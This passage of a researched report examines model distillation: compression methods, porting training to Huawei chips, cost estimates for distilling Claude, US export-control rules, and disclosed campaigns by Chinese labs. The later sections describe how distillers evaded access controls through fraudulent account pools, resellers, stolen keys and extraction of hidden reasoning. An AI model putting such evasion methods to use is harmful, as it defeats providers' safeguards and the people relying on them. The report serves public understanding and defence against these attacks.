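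The team defined six versions of the attention part and nine of the feed-forward part, ranging from the original to nothing at all. That gives 54 combinations per layer and 54⁸⁰, or about 10¹³⁸, possible models, far too many to train. Puzzle gets around this in three steps:

1. Train every replacement part separately, giving it the same input as the original part and penalising differences in its output. This needs about a billion tokens, and about 1,200 parts instead of the 4,320 that training every combination would require.
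2. Estimate how much each replacement harms the model and how much time and memory it saves on the H100. An optimisation program then picks the best combination that stays within set limits on memory and speed.
3. Assemble the chosen parts and distil the whole original into the result. The parts have so far seen only perfect input from the original model, so they need to learn to cope with each other's errors.

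Puzzle's two published students have 51 and 49 billion weights. They kept 98.4% of the original model's benchmark accuracy and produced text 2.17 times as fast. They were trained on at most 45 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for the original. Puzzle needed the original's weights but not its training data.

Even this modest reduction in size matters on the H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. At 8 bits per weight, the original takes up 70 gigabytes and leaves only 10 for conversations, while the 51-billion-weight student leaves 29. The student also needed some porting. Its layers differ from one another, so Bercovich and colleagues had to extend Nvidia's software to run it efficiently.

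Smaller students can gain much more speed. In Chaganti's experiment with news articles, the teacher took about 39 seconds per article on a consumer laptop, or 5.4 hours for 500 articles. The student took 0.8 seconds per article, or about seven minutes for all 500. It was nearly 50 times as fast but only 13 times smaller. Much of the speedup beyond 13 times probably came from the student answering directly, whereas the teacher reasoned through each article first.

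That student is fast, but it closed only 58% of the gap in summary quality. The same trade-off limits how far a frontier model can be compressed. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a model fourfold, and pruning shrank the Minitron models by a factor of two to four. Together, the two methods might shrink the 3-trillion-weight model from 6 terabytes to 375 gigabytes, which would still need five H100s. Matching the 27-billion-weight student's 13.5 gigabytes would take more than 400-fold compression, and nobody has published compression on that scale with little loss.

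Distillation into a much smaller model can reach that size, but the student will be narrower and weaker. A black-box distiller doesn't have to port the teacher and can start from an open model that already runs on the available chips. This most helps people with only a few chips. A company with hundreds of Ascend 950s can run a model with 1.6 trillion weights, so it has less reason to accept a small student.

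### Training on the new chips

A distiller has to train the student as well as run it, and training has proved harder to move to different hardware than running the model. In 2025 DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. It couldn't complete a successful run even with Huawei engineers on site, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. ChinaTalk links V4's delay partly to moving DeepSeek's training software to Ascend, and says DeepSeek still trained the final model on Nvidia chips.

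Small numerical errors do more harm in training because they affect the weights and can then grow. Reinforcement learning is especially sensitive because one program writes the attempts and another updates the weights, and both should compute the same probabilities for the same text. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) reports two mismatches between these programs when training V4-Flash on 64 Ascend 910C chips: an inconsistently applied limit on values inside the experts, and a number loaded at the wrong precision. With both fixed, training stayed stable for 150 updates. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) lists similar symptoms, and its remedy is to load identical weights and data on both kinds of chip and compare the results before a large run.

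By mid-2026, a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips had adjusted all of V4-Pro's weights in post-training, according to the Shenzhen government (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). At the time, Feng (2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*) still described Chinese chips as successful at running models but struggling with training. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips (TechNode, 2026, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*).

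AI may make moving to different hardware cheaper. *TrainBridge* (2026) describes AI agents that optimise training programs after a move from Nvidia to Ascend chips. In one of its five tests, a small language model had to reach the same loss at the same training step as on Nvidia's hardware. The tests used at most eight chips, so they are weak evidence about frontier training.

The successes in post-training matter more to a distiller than the failures in pretraining, because fine-tuning a student on a teacher's answers is a form of post-training. The distiller can download a base model that someone else has pretrained. If 1,000 Ascend chips can adjust 1.6 trillion weights, compatibility problems are unlikely to stop a company from training a student with 27 billion weights. Chip supply is a separate limit. Chow and Chen, in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration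 on V4 model*, report that DeepSeek expected limited throughput for V4 until Huawei could ship enough of its newest chips.

### Mortal computation

Every move described so far depends on being able to use weights outside the machine that learned them. In 2022, Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped name distillation, considered hardware whose weights can't be moved this way. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes his description of ordinary weights as "immortal", because the same file works on another physical copy of the hardware. In what Hinton called mortal computation, the learned values are useful only on the device that learned them, so the knowledge is lost when that device fails.

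A chip could store each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny component, with no two components quite alike. Training would adjust the weights to suit that chip's irregularities. If someone measured every conductance and set a second chip to the same values, the second chip would compute something else because its irregularities are different. Stolen weights would therefore be useless without the original chip. The only way to pass on its ability would be distillation, in which the second chip learns from the first one's outputs.

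That route carries far less information than copying a file. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 3 trillion weights holds 12 trillion bits, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second transfers in 20 minutes. A token from a vocabulary of 32,168 carries at most about 15 bits, so sending 12 trillion bits as text would take at least 800 billion tokens. Generating that many tokens would take about 12 days on all 384 chips in Zuo's system at the speed the team measured. Real text is fairly predictable, so each token carries much less than 15 bits.

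However, the student doesn't need every bit. Minitron kept most of its teacher's performance with about half the weights, and a student that starts from a good base model already has much of what it could learn from the teacher. The calculation shows why distillation gives an approximate, partial copy, but not how good that copy will be.

*Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence may require hardware of this kind, as biological intelligence does. Today's frontier models are far less tied to their hardware. On ordinary computers, a fixed instruction set separates software from hardware, so a program works on every chip that implements that set. AI chips from different makers don't share an instruction set, so engineers have to rewrite the kernels, but they can leave the weights unchanged. Huang's AMD machine read the same file that DeepSeek had published. The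 remaining differences are small rounding effects, and engineers can usually find and correct the ones that matter.

A chip with one model's weights fixed in its circuits would lie in between. Each new model would need new chips, but each model would still be digital, and its developer would keep a file that runs on other hardware. Someone who obtained only the chip might find it very hard to read out the weights, but they could still ask the model questions and train a student model on the answers.

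## Cost estimates: what distillation saves and how chips change the sum

Asking a model questions costs money, and so does everything a developer then does with the answers. Whether distillation makes capability cheap depends on which costs it lowers. A developer who distils another company's model faces four:

total cost = teacher outputs + student training + base model + running the student

Teacher outputs are the text the developer buys. Student training is the computing power used to fine-tune on that text and for any reinforcement learning afterwards. The base model is the pretrained model that becomes the student. Running the student means serving it to users.

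| Cost | Effect of black-box distillation |
|---|---|
| Teacher outputs | A new cost, in place of paying people to write examples or generating them with one's own models |
| Student training | Lower, where imitation replaces some reinforcement learning |
| Base model | Unchanged |
| Running the student | Lower, if the student is smaller than the model the developer would otherwise run |

The unchanged cost is large because it includes pretraining. A distiller can download an open base model instead of pretraining one, but that saving is possible only because the model's publisher already paid for pretraining. White-box distillation can also lower the cost of pretraining, as it did when Nvidia made Minitron 8B.

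### Pricing 151 million exchanges

The largest campaign that Anthropic has reported gives a sense of scale. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, which was after the reasoning traces of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic hasn't published token counts, so any price for the campaign rests on a guess about length. With 5,000 output tokens per exchange, the sum is:

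151 million × 5,000 = 755 billion tokens

755 billion tokens × $25 per million = $18.9 million

The $25 is the list price for every Opus model since 4.5, according to eesel's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026), a software vendor's guide, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* confirms it for Opus 5. The guess about the length of each exchange matters more. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for some earlier campaigns. The table also shows what the same tokens would cost from a stronger teacher, at the $40 per million given in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

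| Output tokens per exchange | Total output tokens | Cost at $25 per million | Cost at $40 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 151 billion | $3.8 million | $6.0 million |
| 5,000 | 755 billion | $18.9 million | $30.2 million |
| 10,000 | 1.51 trillion | $37.8 million | $60.4 million |
| 25,000 | 3.78 trillion | $94.4 million | $151.0 million |

These sums leave out the text that the distiller sends, which costs $5 per million tokens for Opus. This cost is minor for a short question, but a coding agent sends its whole history with every request. At 50,000 input tokens per exchange, the input would add $38 million, or about $4 million if nearly all of it qualified for the lower price of repeated text. A distiller who keeps only one answer in four also pays four times as much for each useful token.

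Subscriptions could make the tokens much cheaper. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers, but the agencies don't say how much. Claude's Max plan costs $100 to $200 a month. Anthropic linked a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts to Alibaba, but doesn't say whether they were subscriptions. If each had been a $200 subscription for three months, they would have cost $3 million in total, or about $4 per million output tokens instead of the list price of $25. Each account would have had to supply about 50 million output tokens a month, worth nearly $1,300 at list price. It is unclear whether the plan's usage limits allow that much.

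Some distillers pay even less. Anthropic describes networks of fake accounts that run on stolen credit cards and stolen API keys (the passwords programs use to reach a model), so someone else pays. Alibaba could plausibly have actually spent anywhere from a few million dollars to around $100 million.

Training on the tokens costs far less than buying them at list price. A model needs about two operations per weight to process a token and about six to learn from it. For a student with 27 billion weights that sees every token once:

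6 × 27 billion × 755 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10²³ operations

A chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second, somewhat under half the 16-bit peak of Nvidia's B300, would take about 34,000 hours to complete one training run. In late November 2026 a B300 rented for $7.19 an hour, according to The Business Times, so the run would cost about $244,000. A real project repeats the training with different settings, but 20 runs would still cost a quarter as much as the teacher's tokens.

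### The price of doing without a teacher

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) directly compares distillation with reinforcement learning. Both methods started from a version of Qwen3-8B that had already trained on a larger model's answers and solved 55.0% of the AIME 2024 problems. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours. On-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800 GPU-hours, about a tenth as many.

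An unauthorised distiller shouldn't expect the same saving. The Qwen team distilled its own larger models with full access to their output probabilities, and the 1,800 hours don't include training those teachers. When the teacher returned only text, most of the methods Luo and colleagues tested did worse than reinforcement learning alone.

The saving also can't exceed what reinforcement learning would have cost. DeepSeek reported that turning its V3 base model into R1 took about 147,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. That is less than 6% of the chip time used to pretrain V3. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a larger share, with a post-training budget of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining, so a teacher that replaces part of this work now saves more than it used to.

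Whether the teacher's tokens are expensive relative to pretraining depends on the training run used for comparison. The $18.9 million in the example is more than three times what DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run, but far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars that CNAS expects a comparison of two frontier-scale runs to cost.

Anthropic's claim that distillers get powerful capabilities at a fraction of the cost is therefore plausible if the comparison is with the full cost of creating the teacher, including pretraining, failed experiments and the staff who designed the tasks. It is much less obvious if the comparison is with the final post-training run the distiller would otherwise have done. Most of the saving probably comes from research the distiller can skip, and no company has published a figure for that.

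### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known cost estimate in this debate is $5.576 million, from DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3. DeepSeek got this figure by multiplying 2.788 million H800-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pretraining accounted for $5.328 million, post-training for only $10,000, and the rest went to teaching the model to handle longer texts.

DeepSeek stated that the $5.576 million covered only V3's official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out the cost of buying the chips, paying the staff and running the company. It applies to V3, although many people took it for the cost of R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous a month later. DeepSeek also distilled reasoning from an internal R1-series model into V3, and the figure doesn't include the cost of training that model.

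The NSA, CISA and FBI call the figure misleading because it omits "the true cost of the data acquired through extensive malicious distillation". They don't estimate that cost, and some of the teachers they list for V3 and R1 came out too late to have been used for the original versions. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were released in August and September 2025, though later versions of DeepSeek's models could have learned from them. The list also includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were available in time.

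When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek denied deliberately training R1 on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that web pages in its pretraining data contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on 1.5 million examples. If the agencies are right about GPT-4o, and it wrote all of those examples at 2,000 tokens each, they would have cost $30,000 at OpenAI's price at the time of $10 per million tokens. DeepSeek would have had to buy about 560 billion tokens to double its $5.6 million cost figure. That figure may well leave out distilled data, but including the purchase price of the data probably wouldn't have changed it much.

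The agencies may instead mean what American companies spent to build models that could write such data. That sum is far larger, and it matters for judging whether a Chinese company could have reached the same result alone. But DeepSeek didn't spend that money, so it isn't one of DeepSeek's costs, just as Meta's spending on Llama isn't a cost to the people who download it.

### When chips are scarcer than money

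Many Chinese developers can afford more chips than they can legally buy, so for them a cost estimate in chip-hours is more useful than one in dollars. The rows below count hours on different chips, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Task | Approximate chip-hours | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|
| Generating 755 billion tokens | 108,000 | The teacher's owner |
| Fine-tuning a 27-billion-weight student on them, once | 34,000 | The distiller |
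| Turning V3 into R1 | 147,000 | The student's developer |
| Pretraining V3 | 2,664,000 | Whoever makes the base model |
| Serving a trillion tokens a day for 90 days | 12,900,000 | Whoever runs the student |

The first and last rows assume a model of R1's size running at 1,943 tokens per second per chip, the speed Zuo and colleagues measured on Huawei's system. Claude may need more computing power per token, and long conversations slow any model down.

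By this estimate, the distiller uses little of the teacher's chip time. About 50 chips could have generated all 755 billion tokens in three months. Even if Claude needs ten times as many, a large company can get 500 chips. It can't easily replicate the teacher's training, but each answer gives it some of the benefit of that training.

Interconnects puts more weight on the borrowed chips. It argues that a developer with more money than chips has few other ways to turn money into computing power, and that getting access to a banned model is far easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of processors. Paying by the token also avoids the commitment of building a cluster. The chip time can add up because much of this work uses many tokens to produce a few good ones. Generating the data for Olmo 3 took millions of GPU-hours.

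Reusing a teacher's answers lowers the cost further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is being able to use the result of one expensive query repeatedly, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a cheaper model translate them, which produced 10,750 examples in two languages for training a Qwen model. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's traces for three successive versions of Qwen: 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Spread over three models, $18.9 million comes to $6.3 million each. Reuse is limited, though, because old answers lose value as teachers improve.

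The largest saving in chips could come after training. Serving a trillion tokens a day for 90 days takes almost five times as many chip-hours as pretraining V3 did. The computation for each token is roughly proportional to the number of weights it uses, so a student that uses a tenth as many weights per token needs about a tenth of the chips. A developer could also train a small model without a teacher, but distillation may let the developer sell a small model where it would otherwise have needed a large one.

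Reinforcement learning is harder to move onto someone else's chips. Interconnects notes that most of its computing cost is in generating attempts, which the student has to do itself. A teacher can write the problems and grade the attempts, and Anthropic reports that Z.ai used Claude for both, but the distiller's own chips still have to produce perhaps thousands of tokens per attempt. For this reason, IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* says that distillation may do little for reinforcement learning, even though IAPS is a think tank that favours government action against distillation.

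### Does distillation weaken or strengthen the case for export controls?

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China to slow Chinese AI development. If a Chinese company can buy the results of American computing by the token, the restrictions achieve less. Anthropic says that distillation undermines the controls in this way, and IAPS agrees that it partly circumvents them. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that the export controls in force that June didn't cover unauthorised distillation at scale.

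Anthropic says much of the quick progress of Chinese models came from distilling American models, so people are wrong to treat it as proof that chip controls have failed. It adds that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, so restricting chips limits both ordinary training and distillation.

The chip-hour estimate supports only part of this. Collecting answers takes an internet connection and many accounts, and a single fine-tuning run in the example would occupy 64 B300s for about three weeks. Chip controls are unlikely to stop a company from doing either, especially since Chinese chips can now handle post-training. The controls have much more effect on pretraining the base model, reinforcement learning and serving customers. Competing with Claude requires all of these, but a company that wants a good coding assistant for its own staff may need only the fine-tuning.

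Distillation can therefore replace some chips and make the remaining ones more valuable. A company with 10,000 chips may gain a lot from Claude's answers, while one with a weak base model and no chips gains little. Where that is true, each chip the controls withhold slows the distiller more than it would without the teacher. This is a better argument for the controls than the claim that distillation itself uses many chips. Interconnects starts from a more sceptical position but reaches a similar policy conclusion, that fully preventing distillation seems almost impossible and restricting chip sales would have far more effect.

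If good Chinese models are evidence that distillation works, and bad ones are evidence that chip controls work, no result can count against the controls. The argument therefore needs an independent estimate of how much distillation contributed. Three people cited by AsiaOne discussed its role without giving a number. A US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with the developers' work said engineering, algorithms and data mattered too.

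### The rule of 19 November 2026

For years the export controls applied to shipping chips but not to renting them. A Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's best processors could, for example, rent ones in Malaysia and use them over the internet. Remote access of this kind was a large part of China's supply. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian account of South China Morning Post reporting, put China's remote access to foreign chips at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

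The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export office, moved to close this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, but the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a less direct mechanism. A supplier needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

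Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027, a period of 90 days, to get a licence, and they must also identify the end users, according to the Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now generally need a licence too, with an exception for American companies. The rule also formally abolished an export category for AI model weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

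"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. BIS places Nvidia's H200 among chips that score below 21,000, and the chip's published speed gives it a score of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore roughly 760 H200s, in one data centre or in several that work as a unit.

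At 40% of peak speed, 760 H200s could fine-tune the student in the example on all 755 billion tokens in about five days. Repeating V3's pretraining on the same chips would take about five months, and that run is small by the standards of late 2026. So the rule still allows the training that distillation directly requires, but makes pretraining and large-scale reinforcement learning much harder on rented chips.

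The rule raises the price of computing power for Chinese developers but not the price of a teacher model's answers. The market seems to have split accordingly. B300 rents fell 7% between the end of October and 24 November, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour, as Asian data centres looked for American customers to replace Chinese ones. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported ten days before the rule took effect that black-market prices for B300 racks had reached $2.8 million. Nvidia was already requiring its cloud partners to reserve 51% of their capacity for customers outside China, so not all of the change is due to the rule. AIAIAI.FYI also cites SemiAnalysis's count of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule.

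Z.ai and Moonshot both expect delays if they lose overseas computing power. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may respond by training at home and running their finished models abroad. Developers would then have to move training to Chinese chips first, though it is the hardest work to move, and they would have another reason to buy whatever they can from an American teacher model instead of computing it themselves.

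## Records of unauthorised distillation and what it did for the developers accused

Most of what outsiders know about unauthorised distillation comes from the companies that sell access to the teacher models. These companies can count the requests that reach their servers and look for signs of who sent them, but they can't see what a distiller does with the answers. Their records are therefore much better evidence that campaigns happened than of what the campaigns achieved.

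### What the teachers' owners have disclosed

Anthropic published its first figures in February 2026, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it sent a letter about Alibaba to US senators and White House officials. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) includes the letter's figures. Anthropic's September report covered seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five.

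| Disclosed | Accused developer | Period | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not stated | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading for reinforcement learning, politically safe answers to sensitive questions |
| February | Moonshot | Not stated | Over 3.4 million | Agent tasks, coding, computer use, vision |
| February | MiniMax | Not stated | Over 13 million | Agent coding, tool use |
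| June | Alibaba | April to June | Nearly 29 million | Software engineering, agent reasoning |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Reasoning traces for agent tasks, software engineering and chip kernels |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Reasoning traces |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning traces |
| September | Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning traces, grading, task writing |
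| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Coding sessions rebuilt as training data, grading |

The two Alibaba counts overlap in May and June, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The September figure is about 122 million higher, and some of those extra exchanges must have taken place before the letter became public on 24 June. Anthropic puts the campaign's peak at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Even at that rate, 122 million exchanges would take about 41 days, but only 37 days separate 24 June from the end of July. The letter's data may have stopped several weeks before 24 June, or Anthropic may have worked out only later that the traffic came from Alibaba.

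The different periods also make it hard to compare companies. Moonshot's September total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but it covers three months instead of two weeks. DeepSeek's count averages about 860,000 exchanges per day, and Moonshot's about 250,000. Anthropic doesn't explain why it chose those two weeks, and they may have been unusually busy.

Not every exchange produces a training example. Anthropic attributed to Z.ai more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June, most of which cleaned up outputs that Z.ai had already collected. Moonshot passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model. It relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of them. These counts measure how much a company used Claude, which sets a loose upper limit on how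 many of the detected exchanges it trained on.

The counts can also be too low. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, according to Anthropic, and MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to Claude and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect its customers' exchanges. Much of this traffic would look like ordinary use on Anthropic's servers, because it consisted of ordinary conversations that someone saved. Anthropic gives no September count for either company.

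OpenAI has published less. In February 2026 it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs, according to Just Security. On 30 September it disclosed a campaign, first seen in early July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, reports 16,000 extraction requests across 4,000 accounts. That is far fewer than Anthropic reported, but the figure seems to count only attempts to extract hidden reasoning, not everything the same accounts asked for. Google also published evidence of Chinese campaigns in February, according to Wildeford and Bearman in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*.

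### How the distillers got access, and how the companies traced them

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so most of the accused developers went through resellers, known as transfer stations. These resellers run large pools of accounts, often under false identities, and replace accounts as the model's owner bans them. Requests also came through cloud platforms and through aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one interface. The NSA, CISA and FBI say the distillers spread their requests over several routes so that no single provider could see a whole campaign.

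Resellers make attribution difficult because one pool of accounts can serve many customers. Anthropic describes a network that managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests. One of the pools Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Dividing such traffic among companies requires deciding who was behind each request, and a mistake could attribute millions of exchanges in the table to the wrong company.

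Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, using internet addresses, data attached to the requests, and shared infrastructure. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The details it gives vary in strength:

- For DeepSeek, the data attached to requests led to specific researchers at the company.
- For Moonshot, the data matched the public profiles of senior staff.
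- For MiniMax, the timing fitted the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

A link to named employees is hard to dismiss, but it is stronger evidence about the employees than about the company. Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects soon after the disclosure, thought the DeepSeek accounts probably belonged to a small team that much of the company didn't know about. That was a reasonable explanation for 150,000 exchanges, but it is much less plausible for the 12.1 million that Anthropic counted over two weeks in July.

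Outsiders can't check these claims directly. Anthropic has not released the request logs, the rules it used to separate distillation from other use, or an estimate of how often those rules are wrong. OpenAI has given even less support for its attribution. It linked the core of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, as Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. One outside study provides a partial check. The Stack's *Stolen valor* reports that eight researchers at seven institutions found signs that Moonshot may have obtained hidden reasoning from American models, and that their paper also implicated Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

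### The joint advisory

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six companies by name: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Their list includes StepFun, which is not in any of Anthropic's disclosures, and omits Xiaomi and SenseTime. The agencies also added versions of GPT, Gemini and Grok to the list of teacher models, and they thought the Chinese government probably knew.

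Their most useful addition is to match students with the teacher models they learned from. They say Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. They also say StepFun improved the coding skills of its Step 4 model with outputs from several Claude and GPT models, and Z.ai collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. These claims are specific enough that readers can check some of them against public dates.

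The agencies' claim about DeepSeek fits poorly with the release dates of its models. They say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025.

| Model on the agencies' list | Release | Early enough for the original V3 and R1? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
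| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", aren't names of models OpenAI sold. The first could mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025. The second is presumably GPT-4.1 nano, also from April 2025. So at most three of the twelve could have been distilled into the original V3 or R1. Four others came out between July and September 2025, too late or nearly too late even for the agencies' own period.

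The agencies may be using "R1" and "V3" for whole families of models. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released new versions of V3 until that December, and those versions could have learned from most of the models on the list. The entry for MiniMax has a similar problem and may have the same explanation. It includes Gemini 3 Pro among the models allegedly used to improve M2, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, a few weeks after MiniMax released M2.

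If the names refer to model families, most of the list is plausible, but the accusation is weaker. The original R1 shocked people in January 2025 because it was a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best at a low reported cost. Its obvious American teacher model was o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, which had been available in preview since September 2024. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of extracting its models' reasoning traces, according to Interconnects. But o1 isn't on the agencies' list, and neither GPT-4 nor GPT-4o is a reasoning model. The agencies may know more than they published, but their list supports the claim that DeepSeek distilled American models during 2025 better than it supports the claim that distillation explains R1.

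Two entries for Moonshot are also odd. One of its listed teachers is gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published, so Moonshot could have run that model on its own machines without deceiving anyone. The claim about Fable 5 is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report of the same month, which describes only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models, an attempt on Fable that Z.ai abandoned.

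### Who is accusing, and what China replied

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse. Chinese developers sell similar services for less, and several give their weights away. Anthropic also openly supports export controls on chips and used the February disclosure to argue for them. The government also has a stake, because distillation is a flattering explanation for why Chinese models kept improving under American restrictions.

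These interests are a stronger reason to doubt claims about what the campaigns achieved, which the accusers can't observe, than claims that the campaigns happened. Anthropic's September account includes details that embarrass the company, which makes it less likely to be invented. Anthropic admits that companies it bars from using Claude used it on an enormous scale, and that some attempts to extract hidden reasoning got past its defences. It also reports that Claude processed surveillance footage for a user who probably belonged to the Chinese military, because Moonshot had relayed the request.

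China's commerce ministry replied to the advisory the next day. Chen and Li (2026) report in the state-run *Global Times* article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, and said distillation was a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The spokesperson accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the US used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. In July the ministry had said that many American companies distil Chinese models.

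The reply makes two defences that don't fit together very well, that the allegations are groundless and that distillation is normal. The second is irrelevant if the first is true, and if everyone distils models, Chinese companies presumably do too. The double-standard argument has some force against people who object to distillation as such, but much less against the complaint about false identities and stolen payment details, which the ministry's reported remarks don't address. Chen and Li are right, though, that the agencies published no evidence with their accusations.

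In private, the two sides were a little closer. Three people told Reuters that American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July and warned that some of the activity could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and said it was open to acting on cases of such theft, but made no concrete promises, according to AsiaOne's copy of the Reuters report.

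TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly before it was published.

### What Chinese documents record

Reuters instead reviewed what Chinese organisations had written about their own work, in more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Attribution is not a problem with these records, because the people who did the distilling reported it under their own names.

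In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They then refined and scored the responses and trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described having GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents that work together on programming problems. They used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such teams.

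Reuters found that the practice had spread from experiments like these into ordinary industry. Companies had built software to automate it, and specialist workers prepared the material. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* reaches a similar conclusion from Chinese research papers, in which it says researchers explicitly aim to imitate how Western models reason.

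This evidence is a more trustworthy record of what people did than the companies' counts, but it describes different projects. Most examples involve small models, modest amounts of data and teachers that were no longer the best available. A company has little reason to publish a paper about obtaining hidden reasoning through fraudulent accounts. The documents make the allegations about flagship models more believable because they show that the skills and tools were widespread, but they don't confirm any particular allegation.

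Chinese government documents bear on the agencies' view that Beijing probably knew about the campaigns. The documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, but Reuters found no instruction to distil American models. Officials who promote distillation across the economy would surely have some idea where its users get their teacher models, though that would not mean they directed the campaigns.

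### The core of the strategy, or one factor among several

The agencies say that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. The US official Reuters quoted took much the same view, but the two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said distillation was only one factor, alongside advances such as better engineering.

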